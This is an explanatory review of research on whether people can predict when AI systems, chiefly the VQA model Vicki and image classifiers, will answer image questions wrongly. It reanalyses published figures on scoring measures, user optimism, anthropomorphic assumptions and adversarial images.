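# Can people predict when an AI system will answer a question about an image correctly?

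## What are people asked to predict, and why ask them?

In failure prediction, a person looks at an image and a question about it, and predicts whether an AI system will answer the question correctly. A typical trial shows a photograph, the question "How many people are there?" and two buttons, one for "the AI will get this right" and one for "the AI will get this wrong". The person chooses one without seeing the AI system's answer.

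In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) gave this task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website where people do short jobs for small payments. A year later, the same five authors added further conditions in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). The later paper repeats several of the 2017 figures to the second decimal, so the two are better read as one body of evidence than as a study and its replication.

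They asked because someone who works with an imperfect AI system has to know when to rely on it. Much research had gone into making AI systems model people's intentions and beliefs, but little into helping people model the systems. The inputs that a system answers wrongly make up its error region, and failure prediction tests whether people can tell if a given input falls inside it.

### The questions and how an answer counts as right

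The system in these experiments does visual question answering (VQA), which means answering free-form questions about images. The experiments draw on a dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built in *VQA*. Crowd workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. They were told to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question, mostly in a single word.

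Those ten answers are the marking key. Under the dataset's official rule an answer earns

credit = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1),

so three matching people are enough for full marks and one or two earn partial credit. The failure-prediction task needs a plain right or wrong, and the 2017 study therefore counted an answer as right if it matched at least 3 of the 10 human answers and as wrong otherwise. The official scoring program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and converts number words to digits, but it does not recognise synonyms: "happy" and "joyful" are different answers, and a defensible answer can count as an error.

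### Why hide the answer?

If workers saw the system's answer, they could check it against the image. Anyone who can see four people in a photograph can mark a count of "2" as wrong without knowing anything about the system, so the experiment would measure how well workers see what is in the image.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can see the image and count the people does not need the system, but they describe four cases in which someone might. A person may look at a bird and not know its species. An analyst may have too much surveillance video to watch. A blind user cannot see the picture, and the operator of a remote robot may not be looking at it. In each case, it would help to know which scenes and kinds of question the system handles badly. The birdwatcher, for instance, might learn to distrust it when the bird is half hidden, badly lit or in an odd pose.

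The paper is explicitly limited to the situation in which the person sees both the image and the question. That excludes the blind user and the robot operator, and in practice the analyst too, because nobody looks at most surveillance video. The birdwatcher fits only partly, because a birdwatcher does not know the answer, whereas the workers nearly always did. Agrawal and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers how old a person must be to answer each of 10,000 questions sampled from the dataset. These workers judged that a child of eight or younger could answer 55% of the questions and that only 5.5% required an adult. The experiments with practice rounds used seven similarly easy questions, including "Is it raining?" and "What room is this?"

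Workers in the experiment see the image, as the birdwatcher does, but they also know the answer, which the birdwatcher doesn't. A worker who knows that the photograph shows seven people can compare that number with what the system is likely to output, while a birdwatcher can only look for signs of difficulty. People therefore probably score somewhat better in these experiments than they would in the real case. This objection is weaker if the task is meant to measure how well people understand a system, which is how the authors mostly present it, because the person then doesn't need to have any use for the answer.

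### Neighbouring tasks

Several other tasks look much like failure prediction, and results from one do not carry over to another without argument.

Knowledge prediction, which the same team introduced alongside failure prediction, asks a worker to pick the exact answer the system will give from a drop-down list of its 1,000 possible answers. This is harder for a newcomer, but it lets experimenters pair an image with a question that makes no sense for it, such as "What are the people doing?" for a picture without people. The system still gives an answer that a person can try to guess, but no answer is correct, so there is no success or failure to predict. In the 2017 study's first round of knowledge prediction, 300 of the 1,000 image-question pairs were irrelevant in this way.

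On ordinary pairs the two tasks are related. A worker who sees five people and correctly predicts the answer "2" has in effect also predicted a failure. But a worker can be confident that the system will miscount a crowd without knowing whether it will answer 4 or 10.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people for a coarser judgment than whether the system would fail on a particular question. Participants attended in person in groups of ten and completed 100 trials in blocks of four, with one question each about an object, an attribute, an action and a count. On every trial they saw the system's top five answers and their probabilities, and after each block they ranked the four question types by how well the system had done. The study measured the correlation between these rankings and the system's actual order of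 strengths. One of the two systems in the study answered 81.21% of action questions correctly and 45.78% of counting questions. A participant who has learned that order can rank the types perfectly without being able to predict which counting questions the system will get right.

In the last of these tasks, people judge an answer they can already see. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, recruited 160 participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and showed them the image, the question and the system's answer. Half of the participants also saw an explanation. Participants rated whether the answer was correct and whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials. They saw every image in colour and did not know that the system had received some in greyscale. Their ratings of the system's abilities show something about how people picture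 a system, but their ratings of correctness mostly do not, for the same reason the 2017 team hid the answer.

### Vicki

Participants in the 2017 and 2018 studies knew the system as Vicki, and the experimenters introduced it to newcomers only as an AI trained to answer questions about images. Vicki was a model from *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016).

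The model first passes the photograph through an image-recognition network (VGG-19, in Vicki's case), which divides it into a grid of locations and describes each location n by a list of numbers, vₙ. It then gives each location a weight aₙ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

v̂ = Σ aₙvₙ,

in which the heavily weighted parts of the picture dominate. This weighting is called attention. Many VQA models of the time applied it to the image alone. Lu and colleagues applied it to the words of the question as well, hence "co-attention". In the variant that became Vicki the two take turns: a summary of the question sets the weights on the image, and the weighted image then sets the weights on the words. The model does this for single words, for short phrases and for the question as a whole, merges the results, and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 answers, the most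 frequent ones in its training data. The answer with the highest probability is the output.

Vicki always gives the same answer to the same image and question, so people have a consistent pattern to learn. It also has to answer every question from a fixed list, so it is certain to fail when the only good answer isn't on that list. Lu and colleagues report that their 1,000 answers cover 86.54% of the human answers in the training and validation data.

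Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that Vicki scored 62.2% on the VQA test set and humans scored 83.3%. The human figure is from the VQA dataset paper, which scored people's answers against other people's. Vicki's figure may be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues report 62.1% for a version that uses ResNet, a stronger image network than VGG. On a companion test set, the VGG version scored 60.5% and the ResNet version 61.8%. The VGG version was much weaker on questions with a number for an answer, scoring 38.4%, while humans score about 83%.

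Vicki's answers also followed patterns. When asked for the colour of a small object such as a soda can, it might give the dominant colour of the whole scene, and it answered "blue" to "What color is the grass?" on a series of mostly blue pictures with no grass in them. It tended to answer "2" to questions that begin "How many". The opening words of a question often determined the answer. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, fed Lu and colleagues' model questions cut short at various points and found that in 49% of cases half the question produced the same answer as the whole. They also found that, for 42% of the 263 questions that were each asked about at least 25 images, the model gave the same answer on at least half of the images.

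These habits came from the training data, where they often gave the right answer. According to *A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021), "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the "How many" questions in the dataset on which Vicki was trained. People ask "What covers the ground?" mainly about images where snow covers it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) paired nearly every question with two similar images that call for different answers, and models trained on the older, unbalanced data did poorly on the new set. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that wrong answers to "how many" questions are very often 2, 1 or 3, the most common right answers in training.

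Knowing Vicki's habit lets a person predict the answer, but to predict whether that answer will be wrong, the person also has to check whether it fits the picture. The habitual answer "2", for example, is correct for a photograph of two people.

Vicki was a strong system in its day, topping the public VQA leaderboard on 3 June 2016, but it was soon surpassed. Fukui and colleagues' (2016) winning entry in that year's VQA Challenge, described in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, reached 66.5% on the test set, compared with 62.1% for the best version of Lu and colleagues' model. Vicki is now outdated, and *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares nine newer models on describing scenes, from 2017 up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

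### Scoring the predictions

Here, a flag is a prediction that the system will be wrong. Suppose a person judges N items, of which the system answers C correctly and E wrongly, so that C + E = N. The person flags F_E of the errors and F_C of the correct answers, and all the other quantities can be calculated from these counts.

- Raw accuracy is the share of predictions that come true: (F_E + C − F_C) / N.
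- The base rate is the share of items the system answers correctly: C / N. It is also the raw accuracy of someone who predicts "correct" every time.
- The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the person flags: F_E / E.
- The false-flag rate is the share of the system's correct answers that the person flags: F_C / C.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and 1 minus the false-flag rate: ½ × [F_E / E + (1 − F_C / C)]. Chance is 50%, whatever the base rate.
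- Optimism is the share of all items on which the person predicts that the system will be right: (N − F_E − F_C) / N.

An invented example shows why raw accuracy is misleading. A system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. One person never flags an answer as wrong. Another flags a fifth of the answers at random (the table gives the expected result). A third looks carefully and catches most of the errors, but also flags some correct answers.

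| | Never flags | Flags at random | Looks carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (of 20) | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 80) | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Raw accuracy | 80% | 68% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| False-flag rate | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Optimism | 100% | 80% | 65% |

The person who paid no attention has the highest raw accuracy. Raw accuracy equals the base rate times (1 minus the false-flag rate), plus (1 minus the base rate) times the detection rate. At a base rate of 80%, performance on the correct answers counts four times as much as performance on the errors, which are what the exercise is about. The distortion grows as systems improve. If the system were right 95% of the time and the careful person kept the same two rates, that person would still score 75%, while the person who never flags an answer would score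 95%.

Optimism is also a limited measure, because it shows whether people expect too much or too little of a system overall but not whether they know where it fails. The random flagger's optimism of 80% matches the base rate exactly, even though that person cannot tell errors from correct answers.

Balanced accuracy treats a missed error and a false flag as equally bad, which they seldom are in practice. It is still the better measure for comparing people with chance, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give successes and failures equal weight in their first experiment. Vicki answered 61.52% of the 1,000 image-question pairs in that experiment correctly, so a worker could have scored 61.52% in raw accuracy by predicting success every time. With equal weighting, that strategy scores 50%. For the later experiments with practice rounds, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report raw accuracy,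 which should be compared with a base rate of 58.29%.

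## How accurate are people who have never seen the system answer?

People who have never seen the system answer predict its success slightly better than chance, but slightly worse than someone who always predicts that it will be right. In the first experiment of the 2017 study, which produced both results, 88 Mechanical Turk workers made predictions about 1,000 image-question pairs. The experimenters drew the questions at random from the roughly 1,400 most frequent ones in the validation part of the VQA dataset and showed each with an image it was originally asked about.

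The workers first filled in a survey about themselves and their views of AI. The experimenters then briefly introduced Vicki, without showing any examples of its answers, and asked the workers to rely on what they already believed such a system could do.

Workers who had never seen the system answer predicted correctly whether it would be right 59.88% of the time. They would have scored 61.52% by always predicting a correct answer, because that is how often the system was right. They were too optimistic, predicting a correct answer 75.46% of the time. Their balanced accuracy was 54.24%, where 50% is chance.

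### How many errors did they catch?

The study does not give a detection rate or a false-flag rate, so the rates below are our own calculations from the published figures.

Take a person who predicts "right" every time and so scores 61.52%. If that person changes one prediction to a flag, the score goes up if Vicki was in fact wrong on that item and down by the same amount if Vicki was right. The gap between the workers' score and 61.52% is therefore the difference between their good flags and their bad ones. Let x be the share of all predictions that were flags on errors, and y the share that were flags on correct answers. Then, in percentage points,

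x − y = 59.88 − 61.52 = −1.64

x + y = 100 − 75.46 = 24.54

and so x = 11.45 and y = 13.09. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Share of all predictions | Vicki was right | Vicki was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers predicted "right" | 48.43% | 27.03% | 75.46% |
| Workers predicted "wrong" | 13.09% | 11.45% | 24.54% |
| Total | 61.52% | 38.48% | 100% |

The detection rate is 11.45 / 38.48, or about 29.8%, and the false-flag rate is 13.09 / 61.52, or about 21.3%. These rates give a balanced accuracy of ½ × (29.76% + 78.72%) = 54.24%, which matches the published figure to two decimal places.

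In plain terms, people missed about seven of the system's errors in ten. They also flagged about one correct answer in five.

A person who flagged 24.54% of the items at random would catch 24.54% of the errors. The workers caught 29.8%, so using the image, the question and their beliefs about AI helped them catch about five more of every hundred errors. Random flagging would have a raw accuracy of 55.9%, four points below the workers' accuracy.

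The workers missed errors on 27.03% of all items, for two reasons that contributed about equally. First, they flagged too few answers. Vicki failed on 38.48% of the items, so the workers would have missed errors on 13.94% of all items even if every answer they flagged had been wrong. Second, they flagged some correct answers, which accounts for the remaining 13.09 points. Telling people to be more suspicious would address only the first problem. Unless they also got better at choosing which answers to flag, they would catch more errors mainly by rejecting more correct answers.

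The paper gives no margin of error for the 54.24% and does not state how many workers judged each pair. If only one worker had judged each pair, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the result would be three standard errors above chance. That somewhat overstates the strength of the result, because predictions by the same worker are not independent. The advantage over chance is probably real but small.

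### Misplaced confidence in counting

The workers' optimism was least justified for questions whose answer was a number, most of which begin "How many". They often expected Vicki to get these right, but Vicki did worst on them. Lu and colleagues report that the version of the model with the same image network scored 38.4% on number questions, compared with 79.6% on yes/no questions and 49.1% on the mixed category that the dataset calls "other".

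VQA models in general, not just Vicki, were bad at counting and had hardly improved. In the same comparison, the best version of the new model beat the baseline from the original VQA dataset paper by 8.7 points on "other" questions but by only 1.9 points on numbers. Without having tried Vicki or seen the photograph, a researcher who followed the field would have known to doubt its answer to "How many people are there?", at least if the photograph showed a crowd. The workers had no reason to know this, and people find it very easy to count a handful of objects.

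People who had never seen the system answer would have predicted much better if they had known which types of question are hard. Even a crude rule would be to predict success on every yes/no question and failure on everything else. Lu and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. Their model scored 60.5% overall and at most 49.1% on other types of question, so yes/no questions must have made up at least 37% of the test. With that share, the rule would correctly predict about 81% of the errors but wrongly predict failure for about 51% of the correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 65%. A larger share of yes/no questions would raise the balanced accuracy further.

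This is an estimate for a different set of questions, and the scores behind it include partial credit, so the figure for the 1,000 pairs could differ by several points. Even so, the gap between 65% and 54% is wide. People can usually tell from the wording when a question calls for a yes or no answer, and can work out that a system choosing between two plausible answers will often be right by luck. The workers either did not reason this way or gave more weight to other considerations.

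### Where did the optimism come from?

The survey gives some idea of what the workers believed beforehand. It had 33 questions on background, use of technology and beliefs about AI. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it in the appendix to the 2018 paper. In all, 321 people responded, many more than the 88 in this experiment.

Between 80% and 90% of respondents thought AI could already recognise faces and infer someone's mood from social media posts. Between 65% and 70% thought it could read handwriting, could write, compose or paint, and could drive a car "fully autonomously", in the survey's wording. No car on sale at the time could drive fully autonomously. When asked what else AI could do, people named translation, speech recognition and detecting some cancers in images, but also predicting sports games and future car accidents. Only 4% thought it could read minds.

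People with such beliefs might well expect Vicki to be right three times out of four, but respondents were much more divided on the survey item closest to Vicki's task, whether AI could describe a photo in a sentence, than on faces or driving. If workers had relied only on general beliefs about AI and images, they should have been less optimistic about Vicki. The introduction may explain some of their optimism, since people who hear that a system has been trained to answer questions about images tend to assume that it can. The easy questions may explain the rest. The experiment can't separate these effects, because every worker got the same introduction and the same kind of question.

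The survey is even less help with counting, because none of its questions were about it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that respondents mostly thought of AI as a system with great computing power that people have programmed to simulate intelligence by exposing it to huge amounts of information. Someone who thinks of AI primarily as a powerful computer could easily assume that it can count. This would explain the misplaced confidence, but nobody tested that explanation.

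Optimism also varied between groups of workers. It averaged more than 90% among those who had first heard of AI in the previous six months and among those who thought that AI could read minds. It averaged less than 57% among those who used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa more than three times a day and among those who were retired or over 60. It isn't clear that daily use of a fallible assistant teaches people to expect mistakes, because the retired workers were just as doubtful and there is no sign that heavy use of assistants was the reason. Some of the groups must have been tiny. If 4% of the 88 workers believed in mind-reading, that group had only three or four people.

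The doubting groups were not necessarily better at the task. Their average optimism, below 57%, was lower than Vicki's actual success rate, so they expected slightly too few correct answers. Scoring by raw accuracy would even have favoured the most naive workers. Someone who predicts failure on a random 10% of the items scores 59.2% on this set, and someone who does so on a random 43% scores 51.6%, although neither knows where Vicki fails.

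### Guessing the exact answer

In the same study, 173 workers new to Vicki also did the knowledge-prediction task, in which they tried to name its exact answer to an image-question pair. The task covered 1,000 pairs, with 25 responses to each. The experimenters did not let these workers go on to failure prediction, because the list of possible answers shows what Vicki can answer and would have changed what the workers expected of it.

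Workers correctly predicted Vicki's answer 24.81% of the time. Always choosing "yes", Vicki's most common answer, would have scored 15.79%. Few of the 1,000 answers on the list are plausible for any given question, so 24.81% is less impressive than the length of the list may suggest. "Yes" is also an easy baseline to beat, since nobody would expect that answer to "What room is this?" A fairer baseline would be Vicki's most common answer to each question. The authors calculated that score only for the later experiment with seven questions, where it was 31.43%, compared with 21.27% for untrained workers.

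Workers could instead have assumed that Vicki was right and answered the question themselves. Of the 1,000 pairs, 700 had a question that suited the image. If Vicki answered these correctly as often as it did in the failure-prediction experiment, a worker who always gave the same correct answer as Vicki would have scored about 43% (0.70 × 61.52%), even with every nonsensical pair wrong. The real figure would be lower, because two correct answers can differ in wording and only an exact match counts, but it would probably still be well above 24.81%. Workers may therefore have lost points by trying to imagine how a machine would get a question wrong, when their own answer would often have been the better guess. Separate results for the pairs that made sense and the pairs that did not would settle this, but the study does not report them.

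Workers under 20 scored highest of any age group, at 35.12%. Workers who had heard of AI only in the past month scored below 20%, as did those who spent less than an hour a day on their devices.

### Is that "better than chance"?

The researchers concluded from the first experiment that people can predict Vicki's failures better than chance even without having seen it before, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues list "better than chance" among the key findings of the 2018 paper. The claim is true if chance means a balanced accuracy of 50%, but the workers were right less often than someone who always predicted success would have been.

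People's flags beat chance if more than 38.48% of them are right, because Vicki was wrong on that share of all items. To beat the strategy of always predicting "correct", more than half of the flags must be right, because a wrong flag loses as much accuracy as a right one gains. In this experiment 46.7% of the flags were right (11.45 / 24.54), so they beat chance but not that strategy.

Balanced accuracy is the right measure of whether newcomers know anything about where a system fails. Always guessing "correct" is a poor baseline for this, because it does well only if the system is right more than half the time, and the workers had no way to be sure of that. With a worse system than Vicki, the same strategy could have scored 30%. It also uses no knowledge about particular questions, so the workers could have a little of that knowledge, as they did, and still score lower than it.

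For someone deciding whether to act on these workers' predictions, the right comparison is the strategy of always predicting "correct", which means accepting every answer Vicki gives. That strategy would have led to fewer mistakes in total. But the total treats missing an error as no worse than flagging a correct answer. Where missing an error does more harm, even flags as poor as these may be worth having.

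In the later practice experiment, an untrained group did predict more accurately than the strategy of always guessing "correct" (62.66% versus 58.29%), but the experiment used only seven questions, each repeated over many images. The result from the 1,000 pairs covers a much wider range of questions, so it is a better guide to how accurately newcomers predict in general.

The wording of the claim grew stronger over time. *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (Chandrasekaran, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that includes this line of work, concludes that people without expertise "can successfully predict" what a neural network will output and when it will fail. That is too strong for people who have had no practice with the system. Their predictions contain some information about its failures, but they miss seven errors in ten.

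## What do people go by when they guess where a system will fail?

People seem to judge mainly by how hard an item would be for a person, and to assume that the system will fail on the same items. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a worker who reasoned this way without having seen any of Vicki's answers. The animals in the photographs were easy to make out, so the worker expected "the robot" to get 90% of them right, unless one picture showed several animals.

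*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) calls this assumption "cognitive anthropomorphism", the mistaken belief that an AI system classifies things as people do. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* calls it "belief projection". In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) mention their earlier work, in which people tended to assume that an AI's decision process mirrored their own.

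This would explain much of the newcomers' optimism about Vicki. Judging by human difficulty works especially badly on questions written to be easy for people and hard for a machine, because almost every question looks easy, including most of those the machine gets wrong.

### When is human difficulty a good guide?

The difficulty people have with an image is a good guide to where a system will fail when the same features cause trouble for both. Blur, darkness and clutter, for example, make it harder for both people and machines to get information out of a picture. In the experiments behind *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, adding noise to images affected the accuracy of both people and image classifiers, which are systems that assign an image one label from a fixed list. For *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* (2023), human annotators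 recorded the pose, size, colour and lighting of objects in a standard set of photographs, and whether something hid part of them. The researchers could then link these factors to classifiers' mistakes, so people who consider whether an object is half-hidden or badly lit are using relevant information.

People who guess from how hard an item is for them will miss the system's errors on items that are hard only for the system, and will flag correct answers on items that are hard only for people. The complementarity experiments, which covered 4,800 images, found clear cases where people would be likely to flag a correct answer. On some images, all six people who tried were unsure and at most one was right, while the classifiers did relatively well. People and classifiers made different kinds of errors even when their overall accuracy was similar.

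Noise in an image is a less dependable sign of failure than it seems. The same researchers tuned their classifiers to noisy images to varying degrees, which changed how well the classifiers handled them. People can't tell from a grainy photograph what a classifier was trained on.

How hard people find an image also stops being a useful guide when they find nearly every image easy. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), participants saw labelled images from two classes and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one correctly, a task closely related to failure prediction. Those in the control group identified 98.1% of the images correctly themselves, so they could hardly use their own mistakes to predict which images the classifier would get wrong.

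A second group in that experiment also saw where an image stood relative to others on the classifier's measure of similarity. According to *Won't you see my neighbor?*, these participants identified 98.9% of images correctly before they had this information and 92.4% in the next block. On one image, only 56% of them got the class right, compared with 99% of the control group. Information from a classifier can evidently change how people themselves classify images, which makes it harder to use their judgments as a fixed measure of difficulty.

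### Ordinary photographs that fool classifiers

If people went only by how hard they found a picture themselves, they could not predict a classifier's mistakes on pictures that people recognise at once. In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested untrained observers on such pictures, using "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that many different classifiers consistently mislabel. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

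In the first of five experiments, observers accurately predicted which photographs image-labelling systems would misclassify. They may simply have picked whichever picture looked less typical of its kind.

Experiments 2 to 4 addressed that explanation by asking observers how a machine would misclassify the photographs. Someone can see that a picture of a bird is odd without knowing that the wrong label will be "sundial". Observers could anticipate the wrong labels too, so they were picking up on more than oddness. These three experiments are closer to knowledge prediction than to failure prediction.

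The first four experiments gave observers two alternatives, so chance was 50%. The fifth showed the photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, and observers could still anticipate the misclassifications. This experiment is the closest of the five to working with a real system, which seldom presents its failures next to its successes.

The authors' explanation is that untrained people can sense how hard a photograph is to label. This is broader than the hypothesis that people go by felt difficulty. An observer can easily see a bird but apparently also notice that the shadow dominates the picture and that the whole image resembles a sundial. People may therefore have at least two cues, their own difficulty with the image and its resemblance to something else.

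Two differences may explain why the newcomers to Vicki did so poorly. First, *When will AI misclassify?* concerns photographs that fool a wide range of classifiers, and the cause of a shared error is more likely to be visible in the picture than the cause of one system's chance error. The newcomers judged ordinary images and common questions, not ones selected because Vicki failed on them. Second, failure on a question depends on the question as well as the image, so a system may fail on an image that looks ordinary, such as a clear photograph of five people.

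The two-alternative format also helps, though probably not by much. Someone choosing between two items doesn't have to decide how many failures to expect overall, so optimism can't hurt the score. A rough estimate of the benefit from the newcomers' figures assumes that each item gives a worker some impression of difficulty, that the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for Vicki's errors and its correct answers, and that workers flag everything above a fixed level. A detection rate of 29.8% and a false-flag rate of 21.3% then put the centres of the two curves 0.27 standard deviations apart. If those workers saw one error and one correct answer side by side, they would pick out the error about 57% of the time. Their balanced accuracy was 54%, so the format alone would add about three points.

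### Can people guess the wrong label?

Zhou and Firestone, two of the three authors, had already run a larger set of experiments on more unusual images in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They told participants that a machine had classified some images as familiar objects and asked them to "think like a machine" and work out the machine's label.

Their Experiment 1 had 200 participants and 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to confound AlexNet, an influential classifier. Each participant saw one image at a time with two labels under it, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

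In later experiments, participants had to pick between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob, and 91% of them still agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. With all 48 labels on the screen at once, 88% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to how machines misclassify images than most people had imagined.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first objected to how agreement was measured. A participant who guesses has a 1 in 48 chance of matching AlexNet's label on each of 48 images, so two matches were enough to count as above chance, and half of the participants with exactly one match counted as well. Random guessing gives a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so it would produce 45% agreement by this method.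 None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated mean agreement, the average share of images on which a participant matched the machine. The table gives their figures for Zhou and Firestone's first seven experiments, with separate rows for 3a and 3b. The last column adds a standard correction for guessing. If a participant knows the label for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of matching the machine, then agreement is A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c).

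| Experiment: images and options | Chance | Mean agreement | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 48.4% |
| 2: same images, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 23.2% |
| 3a: same images, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| 3b: same as 3a, but "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 4: patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 12.5% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
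| 5: altered handwritten digits, nine options | 11.1% | 16.0% | 5.5% |
| 6: photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 47.0% |
| 7: altered 3D objects, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 19.1% |

On the same fooling images, k falls from about 48% when participants choose between two labels to 8% when they choose among 48. If they knew AlexNet's label for about half of the images, k would stay the same, so they must have been ruling out bad options. Ruling out options is easy when the only alternative is a random word, but it helps much less when there are 47 alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues reach the same view from the responses to individual images. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like the object AlexNet names. Others share a colour or a curve with many categories, and on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance.

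In their own experiments, they took ten of the fooling images and replaced the random alternative labels with three that shared an obvious feature with the picture. AlexNet's label for a fluorescent orange curve was "volcano", and the alternatives were now "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. A separate group who had random alternatives chose it 49.8% of the time. The difference between 28.5% and chance was small but statistically significant.

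Changing the images had an even larger effect. Dujmović and colleagues ran a preliminary study to find the most and least recognisable fooling images for the same ten categories. Agreement was well above chance on the most recognisable images and significantly below chance on the least recognisable. Agreement fell to chance overall on fooling images generated by a different method.

Both sides accept that agreement on the original images was above chance, but Dujmović and colleagues argue more convincingly about how strong it was and why. Any measure of how well people predict a machine, such as a score of 74%, depends on the items and alternatives used. In the belief-projection experiments, for example, the designers chose 150 trials so that the model was right on only 50. A participant who always assumed that the model identified the picture correctly would therefore have scored 33%. The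 equivalent assumption scores 58.29% in the practice experiments with Vicki.

This dispute is about which label a machine will give. Zhou and Firestone's participants never had to predict whether that label would be wrong, which is what failure prediction requires. A fooling image has no correct label, and in the experiment with altered digits the participants knew that the machine had misread every digit. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), a blog critique, points out that people who know this look for the cause of the mistake and no longer ask what the image shows.

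In Experiment 3b, Zhou and Firestone dropped the instruction to think like a machine and asked participants what label they would pick themselves. Agreement with AlexNet was 10.0%, almost the same as the 10.1% among participants who tried to predict its answers. The simplest reading is that people who try to think like a machine mostly report what they see. This doesn't hurt their predictions on meaningless patterns, but on a photograph with an obvious correct answer it leads them to predict that the system will succeed.

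The experiment with altered digits shows how hard it is to set one's own answer aside. The 200 participants could not choose the digit they actually saw and had to pick one of the other nine. They matched the machine on 16% of trials, where chance was 11.1%. This was the experiment in which people had a clear answer of their own to set aside, and its result is among the weakest in the table.

### What do people conclude from an error on an easy task?

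If people assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone, an error on an easy task should lower their confidence in a system more than an error on a hard one. A student who can't do long division may still add perfectly well, but one who can't add 2 and 3 probably can't do long division either. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), Raux and Dreyfuss found that people gave lower estimates of an AI system's accuracy after an error on an "easy" task than after one on a "hard" task. Papenmeier and colleagues had found much the same for a predictive model that made errors on tasks described as easy, difficult or impossible.

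The inference is sound for students but often unsound for AI systems, which can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier". People who draw the inference anyway may give up on a useful tool after one silly mistake, a risk that *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* also mentions.

Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks make people less willing to use a tool, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their 577 participants, US adults from Prolific, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. The experimenters arranged for the tool to make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

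Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Hypothesis | Confirmed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Yes | Mean bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
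| Easy-task errors reduce use more than hard-task errors | No | 23 against 25 cents (p = 0.161) |
| That difference is larger when there are several errors | No | The difference was, if anything, 1 cent smaller |
| Three easy-task errors are at least as bad as five hard-task errors, within 5 cents | Yes | Bids were 2 cents lower after the three easy-task errors |
| One easy-task error is at least as bad as three hard-task errors, within 5 cents | No | Bids were 2 cents higher after the one easy-task error (p = 0.050) |

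So the central prediction failed. The one confirmed hypothesis about difficulty gives it little support, because the 5-cent margin was too wide. Going from three errors to five lowered bids by only about 2 cents, and the hypothesis would have held even if difficulty had made no difference.

This result counts against the idea that people punish easy errors more, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they predict by human difficulty. Bids measured belief only roughly. A person who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep up its success rate of 90%, 70% or 50% would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents across that range, instead of 20. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have doubted their skill at it, which would lower bids generally. But since bids changed so little with the number of errors, they could easily miss an effect of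 the kind of error. The kind of error did make a significant difference (p = 0.036) on a secondary measure, a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be.

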